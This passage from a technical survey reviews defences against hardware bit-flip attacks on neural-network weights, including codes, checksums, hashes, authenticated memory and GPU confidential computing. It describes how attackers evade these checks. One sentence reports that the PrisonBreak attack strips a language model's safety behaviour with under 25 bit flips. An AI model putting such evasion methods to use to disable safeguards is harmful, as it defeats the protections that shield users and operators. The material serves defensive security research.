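They estimate that an attacker who knows the unshuffled layout needs about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips do to an unprotected model. The permutation stops this attack completely as long as the key stays secret. They also argue that it makes damage harder for an attacker who has the key, but this was true only for some numbers of errors. At 1,300 errors, an attacker with the key did more damage than an attacker could do to the layout without the permutation.

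A simpler way around SANAI is to attack layers that it does not protect. When Rahaman and colleagues protected 10% or 20% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the protected part did not include the layer that an existing attack targeted. Ten bit flips cut the model's exam score from 71.0% to 27.0%, the same drop as without SANAI. When they protected 30%, the selection included that layer, and the decoder fully restored the score.

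The ranking method also matters. A ranking based only on the size of the weights missed the small layers that attacks on language models target, so Rahaman and colleagues also considered how strongly each weight affects the model's errors. If a network is published, an attacker can compute much the same ranking and look for damaging bits in the unprotected layers. The adaptive attack did not do this, because it could choose only from weights in protected layers.

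All these attacks changed bits in software. Rahaman and colleagues did not test SANAI against Rowhammer on a physical memory chip.

### A checker that only raises an alarm

Rahaman and colleagues also designed a small circuit that checks weights on their way to the multipliers. It uses a weaker BCH code than the software decoder does. Each block has 16 consecutive weights, with 14 check bits hidden in the lowest bits of 14 of them. The circuit detects any error of up to four bits in a block and raises a flag, and the software decoder then corrects the error using its larger code.

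The same 14 check bits could correct two errors per block, but correction would make the code less safe. The check bits can produce 2^14 = 16,384 different error signals (syndromes). One means no error, and a correcting decoder would interpret 8,001 others as one or two wrong bits. It would therefore miscorrect nearly half of all blocks with more than two errors. In tests with three errors per block, this happened 47% of the time. The detect-only circuit catches all of these three-error blocks and accepts a randomly scrambled block only about once in 16,384 times. A correcting circuit would also need a 140-kilobyte buffer on the test design, as much memory as the whole network.

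The checker added 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, without delaying the computation. These figures come from design software and simulation, not a manufactured chip. The accelerator was small, with 64 multiplying units and about 140,000 weights. The checker handles one weight per clock cycle, so an accelerator that reads hundreds of weights per cycle would need many copies of it or a wider circuit. The area figure excludes the decoder that corrects errors, because the decoder runs in software.

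The flag does not stop the computation, so the network may use a wrong weight before the software responds. To benefit from the flag, the system would have to withhold the output, repair the weights and run the network again.

The secret key does not protect this checker from an attacker with precise control over bit flips. The circuit XORs the check bits with secret random bits, which prevents an attacker from reading them or calculating new ones directly. But flipping a masked bit also flips the bit underneath, and a BCH code, like every linear code, misses certain patterns of flips regardless of the data. An attacker who doesn't know the key can therefore flip a sign bit and the check bits that depend on it, of which there are at least four, without triggering the alarm. Keyed interleaving hides these dependencies in the software decoder's code, but the hardware uses fixed blocks of neighbouring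 weights. Preventing such changes requires a check that itself depends on the key, as in SILK, an authentication scheme that also hides its checks in the weights.

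## Checksums and signatures for stored weights, 2020 to 2026

A defender who can reload the weights from a clean copy only needs to detect changes, not repair them, and two stored bits can do this for a group of 512 weights. Since 2020, several schemes have computed short reference values from the correct weights before the network goes into service, then compared them with fresh values while it runs. Their designers often call these values signatures, but they are closer to checksums than to RSA signatures.

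### Sums with secret signs

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, based their checksum on the bit flips that one attack most often makes. They ran that attack, the search method of Rakin, He and Fan, 100 times on each of two image classifiers, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 hit the sign bit of an 8-bit weight. The flips were also scattered across the network.

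RADAR protects each layer as follows:

1. Divide the weights into groups whose members lie far apart in memory, at a secret distance. Li and colleagues used groups of 8 for ResNet-20 and 512 for ResNet-18.
2. Give each weight a plus or minus sign, taken from a secret 16-bit key.
3. Add up the signed weights in each group.
4. Store two bits of the sum, those worth 128 and 256.
5. Recompute the two bits whenever the processor fetches the weights. If they differ from the stored ones, set the whole group to zero.

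Flipping one sign bit raises or lowers the sum by 128, which always changes the bit worth 128. However, two flips in the same group can cancel. Suppose a group contains the weights 5 and −123. Flipping both sign bits swaps their values, so their plain sum stays at −118. If the secret signs are plus for the first weight and minus for the second, the sum goes from 5 + 123 = 128 to −123 − 5 = −128. This changes the bit worth 256, so the check detects the flips. If the two signs are the same, the check misses them. Because the signs are random, the check catches this swap half the time.

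A plain sum detects every pair of sign bits that flip in the same direction and misses every pair that flip in opposite directions. With secret signs, the sum misses either kind half the time, so an attacker can no longer choose a kind that always goes undetected. The signs don't improve detection of accidental pairs of flips.

Lower bits get much less protection. A flip in the bit worth 64 changes the stored bits only about half the time, and a flip in the lowest bit changes them about one time in 128.

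In the attacks on ResNet-18, RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten flips on average. The stored bits took 5.6 kilobytes, and running time rose by 1.8% in simulation. ResNet-20 is a far smaller network, but its weights were split into smaller groups, so it needed 8.2 kilobytes and 5.3% more time. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), the usual checksum for files and network traffic, would have taken 36.4 kilobytes and about 10% more time on ResNet-18. For a network with eight billion weights, RADAR with groups of 512 would need about 3.9 megabytes.

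### Hashes, codes and hidden marks

A hash function condenses data of any length into a short value. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use the Pearson hash, which is only eight bits long. It relies on a table *T* that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. The device goes through a layer's weights in a secret order and updates the hash *h* with each weight *x*:

new *h* = *T*[*h* ⊕ *x*]

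No two entries in the table are equal, so altering a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights are altered, a later change can cancel the effect of an earlier one, which happens by chance 1 time in 256.

HASHTAG hashes only the layers most likely to be attacked. To find them, it estimates how much the network's error would grow if each weight changed sign. Hashing one to five layers was enough to detect all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers. Each hashed layer needs 257 bytes, including its own table. The check took at most 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the network's running time on a small GPU. Intact weights always give the same hash, so there were no false alarms.

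HASHTAG and RADAR measure detection differently. HASHTAG counts an attack as detected if at least one of its flips lands in a hashed layer, whereas RADAR's 9.6 out of ten is a count of individual flips. Catching every flip in ResNet-18 required hashing seven of its 21 layers.

Liu, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators*, also protected only sensitive weights. Their method multiplies these weights by a fixed matrix and rounds the results to a short code. They designed the code to detect attacks but not random flips, which they considered harmless. That assumption is doubtful for language models. Liu and Chen randomly flipped 0.03% of the bits in a small language model, which ruined it in 26 of 500 trials.

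*Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, by Hosseini, Liu and colleagues, embeds a mark in the weights themselves, so no reference values need to be stored. The method adjusts some weights by 1 so that the top two bits of each group's 8-bit sum equal the bottom two. For example, the weights 5, 20, −9 and 3 add up to 19, or 00010011, which starts with 00 but ends with 11. Raising one weight by 1 gives 20, or 00010100, and the pairs match. If the sign bit of the first weight then flips, the sum becomes 10010100 and the pairs no longer match. The adjustments lower ResNet-18's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Between requests, the accelerator computes the sums with its ordinary multipliers by using ones as inputs, much like the checksums in matrix products.

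A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is the most thorough option. It condenses the whole network into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find other weights with the same hash. It therefore detects changes even if the attacker knows the weights and the method, as long as the attacker cannot replace the stored hash. But the device has to read every weight for each check, which takes four seconds for an eight-gigabyte network on a processor core that hashes two gigabytes a second. Hashing each megabyte separately takes the same time and increases the storage for hashes to 256 kilobytes, but it also shows which megabyte contains the fault.

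The table's figures for Liu, Wen and Wang come from Javaheripi and Koushanfar. All the attacks used the search method of Rakin, He and Fan, and none was designed to evade the defence.

| Method | Network | Stored values | Extra time | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | ResNet-18 | 5.6 KB | 1.8% | 96% of flips |
| HASHTAG, two layers | ResNet-18 | 0.5 KB | 0.4% | All attacks |
| Liu, Wen and Wang | ResNet-34 | 302 KB | Not reported | All attacks, with 4% false alarms |
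| LIMA | ResNet-18 | None | None during a request, checks run in between | All attacks |
| SHA-256 | Eight billion weights | 32 bytes | 4 s per check | Any change |

*DeepNcode* (2024) instead re-encodes the weights, which adds at least 50% to their memory.

### How long a fault survives

RADAR checks weights each time the processor fetches them, so a fault that it can detect never reaches the computation. With periodic checks, a fault that occurs at a random moment survives for half the checking period on average. If a device hashes eight gigabytes of weights once a minute, the check occupies one core for 7% of the time, and the fault lasts about 30 seconds. In that time, a service that answers 100 requests a second would give 3,000 answers with the altered weights. An attacker also has enough time to flip several bits between checks. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*,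 hammering one row took 0.4 seconds, so a backdoor with ten flips would take about four seconds.

Spreading the work over many requests avoids long pauses. Suppose that each inference (one run of the network) checks a random 1% of the groups. The probability that one altered group escapes *n* inferences is

0.99^*n*

which is 0.37 after 100 inferences and about 0.01 after 460. If the attack alters ten groups, 46 inferences are enough to bring the probability that all of them escape down to 0.01. Attacks that need only one flip, as on some language models, are therefore the hardest to catch this way.

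Checking the groups in a fixed rotation would always find a lasting fault within 100 inferences. Random sampling is better only against an attacker who can predict the rotation and remove the fault in time, for instance by making the device reload the weights. Neither method finds a fault that the check cannot detect, such as two flips that cancel under RADAR's secret signs. Those flips cancel at every check until the defender chooses new signs and computes new reference values from a clean copy.

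Even a brief change to the weights can do lasting harm, because the device cannot retract an answer once someone has acted on it. An attacker with a backdoor may need only one wrong answer. According to *TFL*, the PrisonBreak attack disables a language model's safety behaviour with fewer than 25 bit flips, after which the attacker can request harmful text until the next check.

A network in training is at risk for longer. Training sometimes repairs a fault, but *DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, uses temporary changes in the weights to leave a permanent backdoor. Fixed reference values don't help during training, because the weights change at every step.

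### After an alarm

Reloading restores the exact weights. At five gigabytes a second, reloading the eight-gigabyte network takes 1.6 seconds, or much less if the check has narrowed the fault to one block. The memory cells are still as weak, so the device should put the fresh copy in different rows. Otherwise, the attacker can flip the same bits again.

Setting a failed group of weights to zero is faster than reloading it and needs no clean copy. This works because most weights are already close to zero. Ten bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and RADAR's zeroing restored it to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and 60.7% with groups of 512. Accuracy returned to 69.0% with LIMA's smallest groups, which contain seven to nine weights. Hosseini and colleagues recommend zeroing as a temporary measure for systems such as self-driving cars, which may miss a deadline while they reload.

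But an attacker can also exploit zeroing. With groups of 512 weights, ten flips make the device erase up to 5,120 weights, and the attacker can choose the groups that matter most to the network's accuracy. Li and colleagues did not test such an attack. To limit the damage, a device should cap the number of groups it erases before it reloads the weights or stops.

Stopping inference when a check detects an error prevents wrong answers but lets an attacker shut down the service with one detectable bit flip. Repeating the inference does not help against altered weights. When DeepDyve's smaller network disagrees with the main one, DeepDyve repeats the inference and accepts the second answer, even if it is the same wrong answer.

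### Attackers who know the check

Protecting only some layers fails against an attacker who knows which ones. Hosseini and colleagues tested the scheme of Liu, Wen and Wang by flipping bits only in the unprotected layers of ResNet-18, and every attempt ruined the network undetected. With one layer protected, the attack needed 22.8 flips on average, compared with 22.6 with none protected.

HASHTAG with two hashed layers would probably fail in the same way. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the device hashes, but their test attack did not use this knowledge. Hashing all 21 layers of ResNet-18 would take only 5.4 kilobytes, but it would take more time. The older scheme is much harder to extend to a whole network. *Don't Knock!* estimates that covering all of ResNet-34, which has about 22 million weights, would take 375 megabytes and 834 seconds. The time estimate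 assumes that the work grows with the square of the number of weights. Processing the weights in blocks would probably avoid this growth.

An 8-bit hash is also too short if the attacker can keep trying. A second, blindly chosen flip in the same layer has a 1 in 256 chance of hiding the first. At 0.4 seconds per flip, 256 attempts would take less than four minutes of hammering, plus the time to reload after each alarm. A 32-bit hash would raise the average number of attempts to about four billion.

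Li and colleagues tried two ways around RADAR on ResNet-20. First, they added ten flips in the opposite direction to cancel the original ten. This worked well when each group consisted of neighbouring weights, but not when the weights in a group were spaced a secret distance apart. Second, they attacked the bit below the sign bit, which took about 30 flips instead of ten. Storing a third bit of the sum detects that attack, but the attacker can then move down another bit. *Don't Knock!* suggests that a backdoor could also avoid the top bits, but does not test this. Storing the lowest nine bits of the sum would catch any single flip and take about 25 kilobytes for ResNet-18.

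RADAR's 16-bit key presumably repeats within a group of 512 weights, so weights 16 places apart always get the same sign in the checksum. An attacker who discovered the grouping could choose two such weights, flip their sign bits in opposite directions and pass the check every time.

LIMA held up well in its designers' tests against attackers who knew the exact grouping, but the tests limited the number of flips per memory page. When attackers could flip one bit per page, every attempt failed. When they could flip two, and groups held up to 147 weights, they ruined ResNet-18 undetected, but needed about 105 flips instead of 14. They paired each flip in a top bit with one in the matching low bit so that the mark still matched the weights. The *ROBBIN* backdoor has since used about five flips per page, so defenders can't safely assume either limit.

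Hosseini and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to find the grouping. A layer with 2.4 million weights and groups of 144 has about 340 million possible groupings, but anyone with a copy of the marked weights could use a computer to test them all quickly offline. Every group has matching bits under the right grouping, but only about a quarter do under a wrong one. RADAR and HASHTAG avoid this problem as long as their reference values stay secret.

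### Where the reference values are kept

RADAR and HASHTAG both assume that secrets and reference values are stored in on-chip SRAM, which Rowhammer does not affect. RADAR depends on this assumption, because if its two bits per group were in ordinary memory, an attacker could flip a weight's sign bit together with the stored bit worth 128 and pass the check about half the time. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that HASHTAG's values would be safe even in DRAM, because they occupy less than five kilobytes and are hard to hit. A random flip in those values would only cause a false alarm, but an attacker who had taken over the machine could replace the values.

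SRAM is not completely safe either. Lee and colleagues describe attacks that read secrets from the SRAM of general-purpose processors after a power interruption, and they think these attacks might work on accelerators. An attacker who read the secret signs or the secret order could prepare bit flips that pass the check. With a cryptographic hash, reading the reference value doesn't help the attacker, who has to change it.

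The host computer is the bigger risk. Whoever controls its operating system can change the weights and the reference values together, or switch off the check. GPUThor gave an ordinary program that level of control on one graphics card. The comparison should run on the accelerator or a separate security chip, with reference values that the host cannot write. The owner can also sign the hash, so that the chip only has to protect the public key that verifies the signature.

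The check also has to read the same data as the multipliers. *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) flips a bit in the page table, so that the network fetches a block of weights from the wrong place in memory. A checker that reads the original location would find nothing wrong. Checking the weights is also not enough for networks compiled into standalone programs, because bit flips can alter the code as well. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that existing defences fell short for these networks. This code does not normally change while it runs, so a hash could cover it too.

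### Monitoring with performance counters

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) checks each layer's output instead of the stored weights. Hardware counters record statistics of the output, such as its average and the share of zeros, and a small classifier compares these with a profile of the intact network. The reference data fit into a few kilobytes on the chip, and the hardware does not grow with the number of bit flips it has to detect. In a circuit design, the method added less than 4% to the area and less than 3% to the energy, but about 10% to the running time.

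BARE-AI detected attacks less reliably than a hash. For 32-bit floating-point weights, it detected 95 to 98% of attacks on exponent bits, but only 70 to 75% of attacks on fraction bits, which do less damage. On language models, the rate ranged from 74 to 95%. BARE-AI still detected an attack optimised to keep the statistics normal in about 94% of cases.

False alarms are a larger problem. The rate was 4.2% in tests with a single random flip. If that applies to each inference, a device that processes 30 images a second would raise more than one false alarm a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would help only if the errors are independent, and similar images may well cause similar errors. The detection rates come from a large classifier in software, while the hardware figures are for a much smaller one, for which no detection rates are reported.

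BARE-AI repairs a network by resetting unusually large weights to their layer's average. In one test, this restored ResNet-18 from 0.1% to 67.4% accuracy, but it raised a language model with about one billion weights only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack. After another attack flipped the signs of 100 large weights in a ten-category ResNet-18, the repair raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 46.9%. This is probably because flipping a large weight's sign barely changes its distance from an average near zero, so the repair cannot distinguish damaged weights from intact ones. *SBFA* describes flips that keep a weight within its layer's normal range, which this repair would miss.

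The counters may still be useful for deciding when to run a full check. After an alarm, the device could hash the weights immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled check, and reload them only if the hash is wrong. Each false alarm would lead to four seconds of hashing for an eight-gigabyte network, so false alarms would have to be far less frequent than they were in these tests of BARE-AI.

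## Authenticating accelerator memory with secret keys, 2020 to 2026

Checksums and hashes protect weights only if an attacker cannot replace the reference values. A message authentication code (MAC) removes this condition because an attacker cannot compute a valid tag without the chip's secret key. Tags are usually 8 or 16 bytes long, and a guess at an 8-byte tag has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being correct. The tags can therefore be stored beside the weights in external memory, and the chip has to protect only a 16-byte key and a few counters.

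A MAC would also catch the three-bit error that ECC turned into a four-bit error on the RTX A6000, since any change to the data requires a new tag. The tag covers the block's address as well as its contents, because otherwise an attacker could copy a valid block and its tag to another address and make the network use the wrong layer's weights.

Most designs with MACs also encrypt the memory, but encryption alone does not detect changes. In counter mode, a common method, the chip generates random-looking bits from the key and XORs them with the data. Suppose the weight is 5, or 00000101, and the random-looking bits are 10110010. The memory then holds 10110111. An attacker who knows neither the key nor the weight can still flip the top bit of that byte, which holds the encrypted sign bit. The chip then decrypts the byte to 10000101, which is −123.

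### Old data with a valid tag

In a replay attack, the attacker writes old data back to memory with its old tag. For example, if the owner of a network fixes a defect and loads the corrected version, an attacker who recorded a block of the old weights and its tag can write both back. The tag passes the check because the chip computed it for that block at that address. Attackers have more opportunities to replay intermediate results, because the chip overwrites the same addresses at every request.

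To prevent replay, the chip includes a version number in each block's tag and increases it each time it writes the block, so an old tag no longer matches. The chip must then keep track of the current version of every block. A general-purpose processor writes to its blocks in no fixed pattern, so it needs a separate number for each and has to store them in external memory. Intel's SGX, a protected mode for processors, uses a 56-bit number for every 64-byte block, which adds 11% to storage and memory traffic. Eight gigabytes of memory requires 125 million of these numbers, and they also need protection, since an attacker could replay the old number along with the old block.

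A hash tree protects the version numbers against replay. In one common form, the chip groups the version numbers in eights and computes a tag for each group, using another version number from the level above. It groups these higher-level numbers in eights too, and continues until a single number remains, which it keeps on the chip. To replay one block, an attacker would have to replay every number above it, including the one on the chip. Each added level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, but can add another memory access to every read.

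### A schedule known in advance

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) showed in *MgX* that a neural-network accelerator needs neither the stored version numbers nor the tree, because it can compute each version number itself. The weights are read-only while the network is in use, so they can all share one version number, which increases only when the owner loads new weights.

Intermediate results change constantly but in a known order. The accelerator computes one layer after another and usually writes each layer's output once, so the request and layer numbers together identify the version. If an attacker replaces the output of layer 3 in request 1,000 with the old one from request 999, the check fails because the old tag belongs to version (999, 3), not (1000, 3). The accelerator needs only two extra registers, one counting requests and one counting changes to the weights. With 8 bits for the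 layer and 56 for the request, it can process 2^56 requests before it has to change its key.

Many blocks can safely share a version number because each tag also covers an address. The only requirement is that the accelerator never writes to the same address twice under one version number. Reads can occur in any order, and the accelerator can skip unneeded writes, as some networks do to save work.

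*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to machines whose host computer an attacker may control. The host still schedules the work and supplies the version numbers for reading intermediate results, so a compromised host could supply an outdated number or run the layers in the wrong order. The accelerator therefore hashes every instruction with its arguments. It signs this hash together with hashes of the input, weights and output, so the user can check what the accelerator ran. Signing took 4.8 milliseconds on a prototype.

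Both designs also save traffic by having each tag cover a larger block, since accelerators move data in bigger pieces than processors do. The table gives the average overhead for running networks. "Standard" means a design that uses stored version numbers and a tree.

| Protection | Data per tag | Extra memory traffic | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, in the MgX tests | 64 bytes | 29.0% | 15% |
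| MgX | 1 KB | 0.8% | Under 1% |
| Standard, in the GuardNN tests | 64 bytes | 35.3% | 25% |
| GuardNN | 512 bytes | 2.4% | 1.05% |

The MgX traffic figure is easy to check, since an 8-byte tag for every 1,024 bytes is 0.8%. The GuardNN time is less certain, because the same paper gives an overhead of 5% for one network, VGG. All these figures come from simulations. The GuardNN prototype ran up to 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator, but it encrypted its memory without authenticating it, so it would not have detected flipped bits.

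The extra circuitry matters more on small chips. For an accelerator like Google's first TPU, a large data-centre chip, Hua and colleagues estimated that 344 small encryption engines would keep up with the memory and add 0.3% to the area. In *SecureLoop* (2023), Lee, Yan and colleagues calculated that for Eyeriss, a low-power research chip, three fast engines (one each for weights, inputs and outputs) would take about 35% as many logic gates as the whole accelerator.

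### How much data one tag should cover

Larger blocks need fewer tags, but the chip cannot check a tag until the whole block has arrived. The table shows this trade-off for 16-byte tags, an 8-gigabyte network and a memory that delivers 4 bytes per clock cycle.

| Block size | Extra storage | Tags for the network | Cycles until the block is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 25% | 2 GB | 16 |
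| 512 bytes | 3.1% | 250 MB | 128 |
| 8 KiB | 0.2% | 16 MB | 2,048 |

Shorter tags take less space but are easier to guess. Large blocks waste traffic when the chip needs only part of a block, because it has to fetch the whole block to check the tag.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which one layer writes its intermediate results as three vertical strips, each with its own tag, and the next layer reads them as four quarters. The first quarter overlaps two strips, so the accelerator has to fetch both in full, which doubles the traffic. It could instead read everything once and compute new tags for the quarters, but that also takes time and traffic. SecureLoop searches for block sizes and an order of work that suit both layers. Its schedules were up to 33.2% faster than those from an ordinary scheduling tool on the same protected accelerator. Weights are less of a problem, because the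 owner can arrange them in advance in the order in which the chip will read them.

An accelerator can also avoid the wait by computing first and checking later. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes combining the tags of a whole layer into one and keeping it on the chip, which removes most of the tag traffic. Until the check is complete, the accelerator works with data that may be wrong. It can withhold the answer until then, but the altered data may already have determined which address it reads next, and an attacker watching the memory bus can see that address.

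### Hiding a keyed check in 4-bit weights

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is designed for language models with 4-bit weights. It combines one large tag per 8 KiB with small checks that the chip can verify early. The small checks take no extra memory because SILK hides them in the lowest bits of the weights.

Each check covers a unit of 256 bytes, or 512 weights, and is 36 bits long. Overwriting the lowest bits of 36 fixed weights would be simple but harmful, because in a 4-bit weight even the lowest bit matters. SILK instead spreads the check over all 512 lowest bits. Each check bit is the XOR of a secret selection of them:

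*H*·*z* = *c*

Here *z* is the list of lowest bits, *c* is the required check, and the secret matrix *H* determines the selections. Many values of *z* satisfy the equation, so the software that prepares the weights can choose one that does little damage.

In a small example, the four weights 5, −3, 2 and 6 have lowest bits 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first check bit is the XOR of the first, second and fourth of these bits, and the second check bit is the XOR of the second, third and fourth. The weights give the check bits 01, but the key requires 11. Changing 5 to 4 produces the required bits, as does changing both 2 to 3 and 6 to 7. If the first weight multiplies an unusually large input, the second option may do less harm even though it alters two weights.

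SILK makes these changes while rounding the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method that compensates for each rounding error by adjusting weights it has not yet rounded. The same adjustments compensate for the embedded checks. On TinyLlama, a small language model, checks in fixed positions raised perplexity by 29.5%. Choosing the least harmful bits reduced the increase to 0.45%, and compensation reduced it to 0.07%. Across all the 4-bit models tested, with up to 14 billion weights, the average increase was below 0.4%. Accuracy on six standard tests changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

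### The chain and its three gates

Embedding a check changes the data it is supposed to protect. SILK avoids this circularity by chaining the units. Each unit's check is calculated from the upper three bits of each weight in that unit and from all the data in earlier units. The unit's own lowest bits are left out and enter the calculation for the next unit instead. If an attacker changes any bit in a unit, the required check changes unpredictably for that unit or, at the latest, for the next one. After 32 units, a separate 16-byte tag covers the whole 8 KiB, including the lowest bits of the last unit.

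The checks control what the accelerator may do with the data:

| Gate | Condition | The chip may then | Chance that altered weights pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The unit's own check is correct | Keep the unit in a buffer | Up to about 1 in 2^27 per attempt |
| Confirm | The next *N* checks are also correct | Compute with the unit | 1 in 2^30 for *N* = 1, 1 in 2^61 for *N* = 2 |
| Commit | The 16-byte tag is correct | Send results off the chip | 1 in 2^122 |

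An attacker would normally have one chance in 2^36 of passing a 36-bit check. But SILK selects harmless changes when it can, and an attacker who knows this can learn something about the secret matrix from the stored weights. In tests, this improved the attacker's odds by a factor of up to 2^9, so one correct check is not enough to start the computation. The later checks depend on the hidden internal state of the chain, so knowing the matrix does not help with them.

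The other two probabilities allow for repeated attempts. After 64 failures, the chip locks the key. The chance that altered weights are ever confirmed is then at most about

C(64 + *N*, *N*) / (2^36 − 64)^*N*

For *N* = 1, this is 65/2^36, or about one in a billion. Qi and colleagues tested the formula with checks of only 4 to 8 bits, so that attacks would succeed often enough to measure, and the results were consistent with it. They only calculated the chances for the full-length checks, because successful attacks would be too rare to measure.

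The lock also gives an attacker a way to deny service, which Qi and colleagues do not aim to prevent. Sixty-four detected errors would make the key unusable, and a new key requires embedding all the checks again, which takes about twice as long as rounding the weights with GPTQ alone. Errors that ECC has already corrected do not count towards the limit.

SILK also protects data that the network produces while running, including the KV cache, in which a language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. There is no time to search for harmless changes to this data, so SILK uses a spare code. Many 8-bit formats use only the values from −127 to 127, and SILK makes −128 a second way of writing zero. Each zero can then carry one check bit without changing its value. When a unit has fewer than the 32 zeros it needs, SILK puts the remaining check bits in the lowest bits of other values.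 In 8-bit KV caches, 85.4% of the check bits were stored this way, but accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by only 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The chip keeps a short record of each growing stream, so an attacker cannot replay an old version.

### What the early checks save

The main comparison is with guards that store a 4-byte tag for each small unit and a 16-byte tag for each group of 32 units. The table shows the time added when reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, at 4 bytes per cycle.

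| Guard | Added time |
|---|---|
| SILK | 0.41% |
| Separate tags, 256-byte units | 1.95% |
| Separate tags, 512-byte units | 1.19% |
| One tag per 8 KiB, checked after computing | 0.25% |

The last guard is faster than SILK but lets the accelerator compute with unverified weights. It loses its speed advantage when the data contain the address of the chip's next read, because the chip must then wait for the whole 8 KiB. Language models use such reads to find parts of the KV cache. These reads added 6.07 percentage points to the last guard's time and 0.41 to SILK's.

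SILK needs 28% more logic than the guard with 256-byte units. Including its memory, the SILK guard takes up an area equal to 25% of the test accelerator, which had only 1,024 multipliers. The share should be smaller on a larger chip, although a faster memory would also need a faster guard. To fetch 512 bytes of weights from a random location, SILK transfers 8.7 times that amount because it has to begin at the start of a chain. With *N* = 4, a guard that waits for one tag per 8 KiB was also faster in the worst case, at 3.1% added time compared with 4.6%, but it needed a 32-kilobyte buffer instead of 2.5 kilobytes. Qi and colleagues simulated the circuits in detail but did not manufacture a chip.

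### Faults inside the trusted chip

SILK, MgX and GuardNN all rely on the chip itself working correctly, and Qi and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks. A laser could change a weight in the on-chip buffer after its check, or a glitch could corrupt a multiplier's result. A glitch could also change the result of a tag comparison or put the logic behind the three gates into the wrong state, and a longer tag would not prevent either fault. The guard therefore needs the same spaced state codes, duplicated signals and sensors as the control logic of a security chip, and the multipliers need checksums on their results.

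### Confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs

Confidential computing is the nearest commercial equivalent to these designs. It is meant to keep a cloud provider from reading or changing a customer's code and data, even though the provider controls the host computer. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose protection extends to the GPU. Before sending secrets, the customer checks a signed report showing that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware.

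In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) report that data entering or leaving the GPU are encrypted and authenticated. Each message carries a tag, and the two ends count messages separately, so a replayed message fails the check. When several GPUs work together, Nvidia's Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the links between them, but the newer Blackwell GPUs do.

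This protection ends when the weights reach the GPU's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe no encryption or authentication of the stacked HBM. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, states that data stays unencrypted in HBM and the GPU's cores. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the system on an H100, also reports that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while a program runs.

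Leaving this memory unencrypted keeps the overhead low because the GPU can read its weights at full speed. In Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, throughput on a Blackwell system fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, mainly because of encrypted transfers and extra work at the start of each task.

One current product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, does encrypt traffic between the GPU and its separate memory chips, according to release notes from Nvidia (2025). The notes do not mention authentication, nor do they mention memory encryption for the B200 or the Hopper GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that the newer Vera Rubin system protects GPU memory, but does not specify how. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions only encryption of data travelling between that system's GPUs and processors.

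On Hopper and the B200, confidential computing therefore verifies the weights when they enter the GPU, but not each time the multipliers read them. If a bit flips in HBM afterwards, no tag check fails. Only ECC can catch the error, and it may miss or miscorrect three flips in one word. The signed report does not reveal the flip either, because it normally covers the GPU's state at startup.

Confidential computing keeps other customers' hammering programs off the GPU, because each GPU is assigned to a single virtual machine in the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. Their threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and Gu and colleagues exclude probing the HBM.

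If the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts without authenticating, the effect of a bit flip in memory depends on the encryption method. In counter mode, flipping an encrypted bit would flip the same bit of the weight. Other methods would scramble a whole 16-byte block, which prevents the attacker from choosing the new values but damages more weights. Each of the eight 16-bit floating-point weights in a scrambled block has an even chance of having its top exponent bit set, which gives it a magnitude of at least 2 or makes it infinite or "not a number". The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight is 255 in 256.

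Operators who want to detect flips that ECC misses therefore have to add their own check. They could run periodic hash checks from inside the protected virtual machine, where the host cannot change the reference value.
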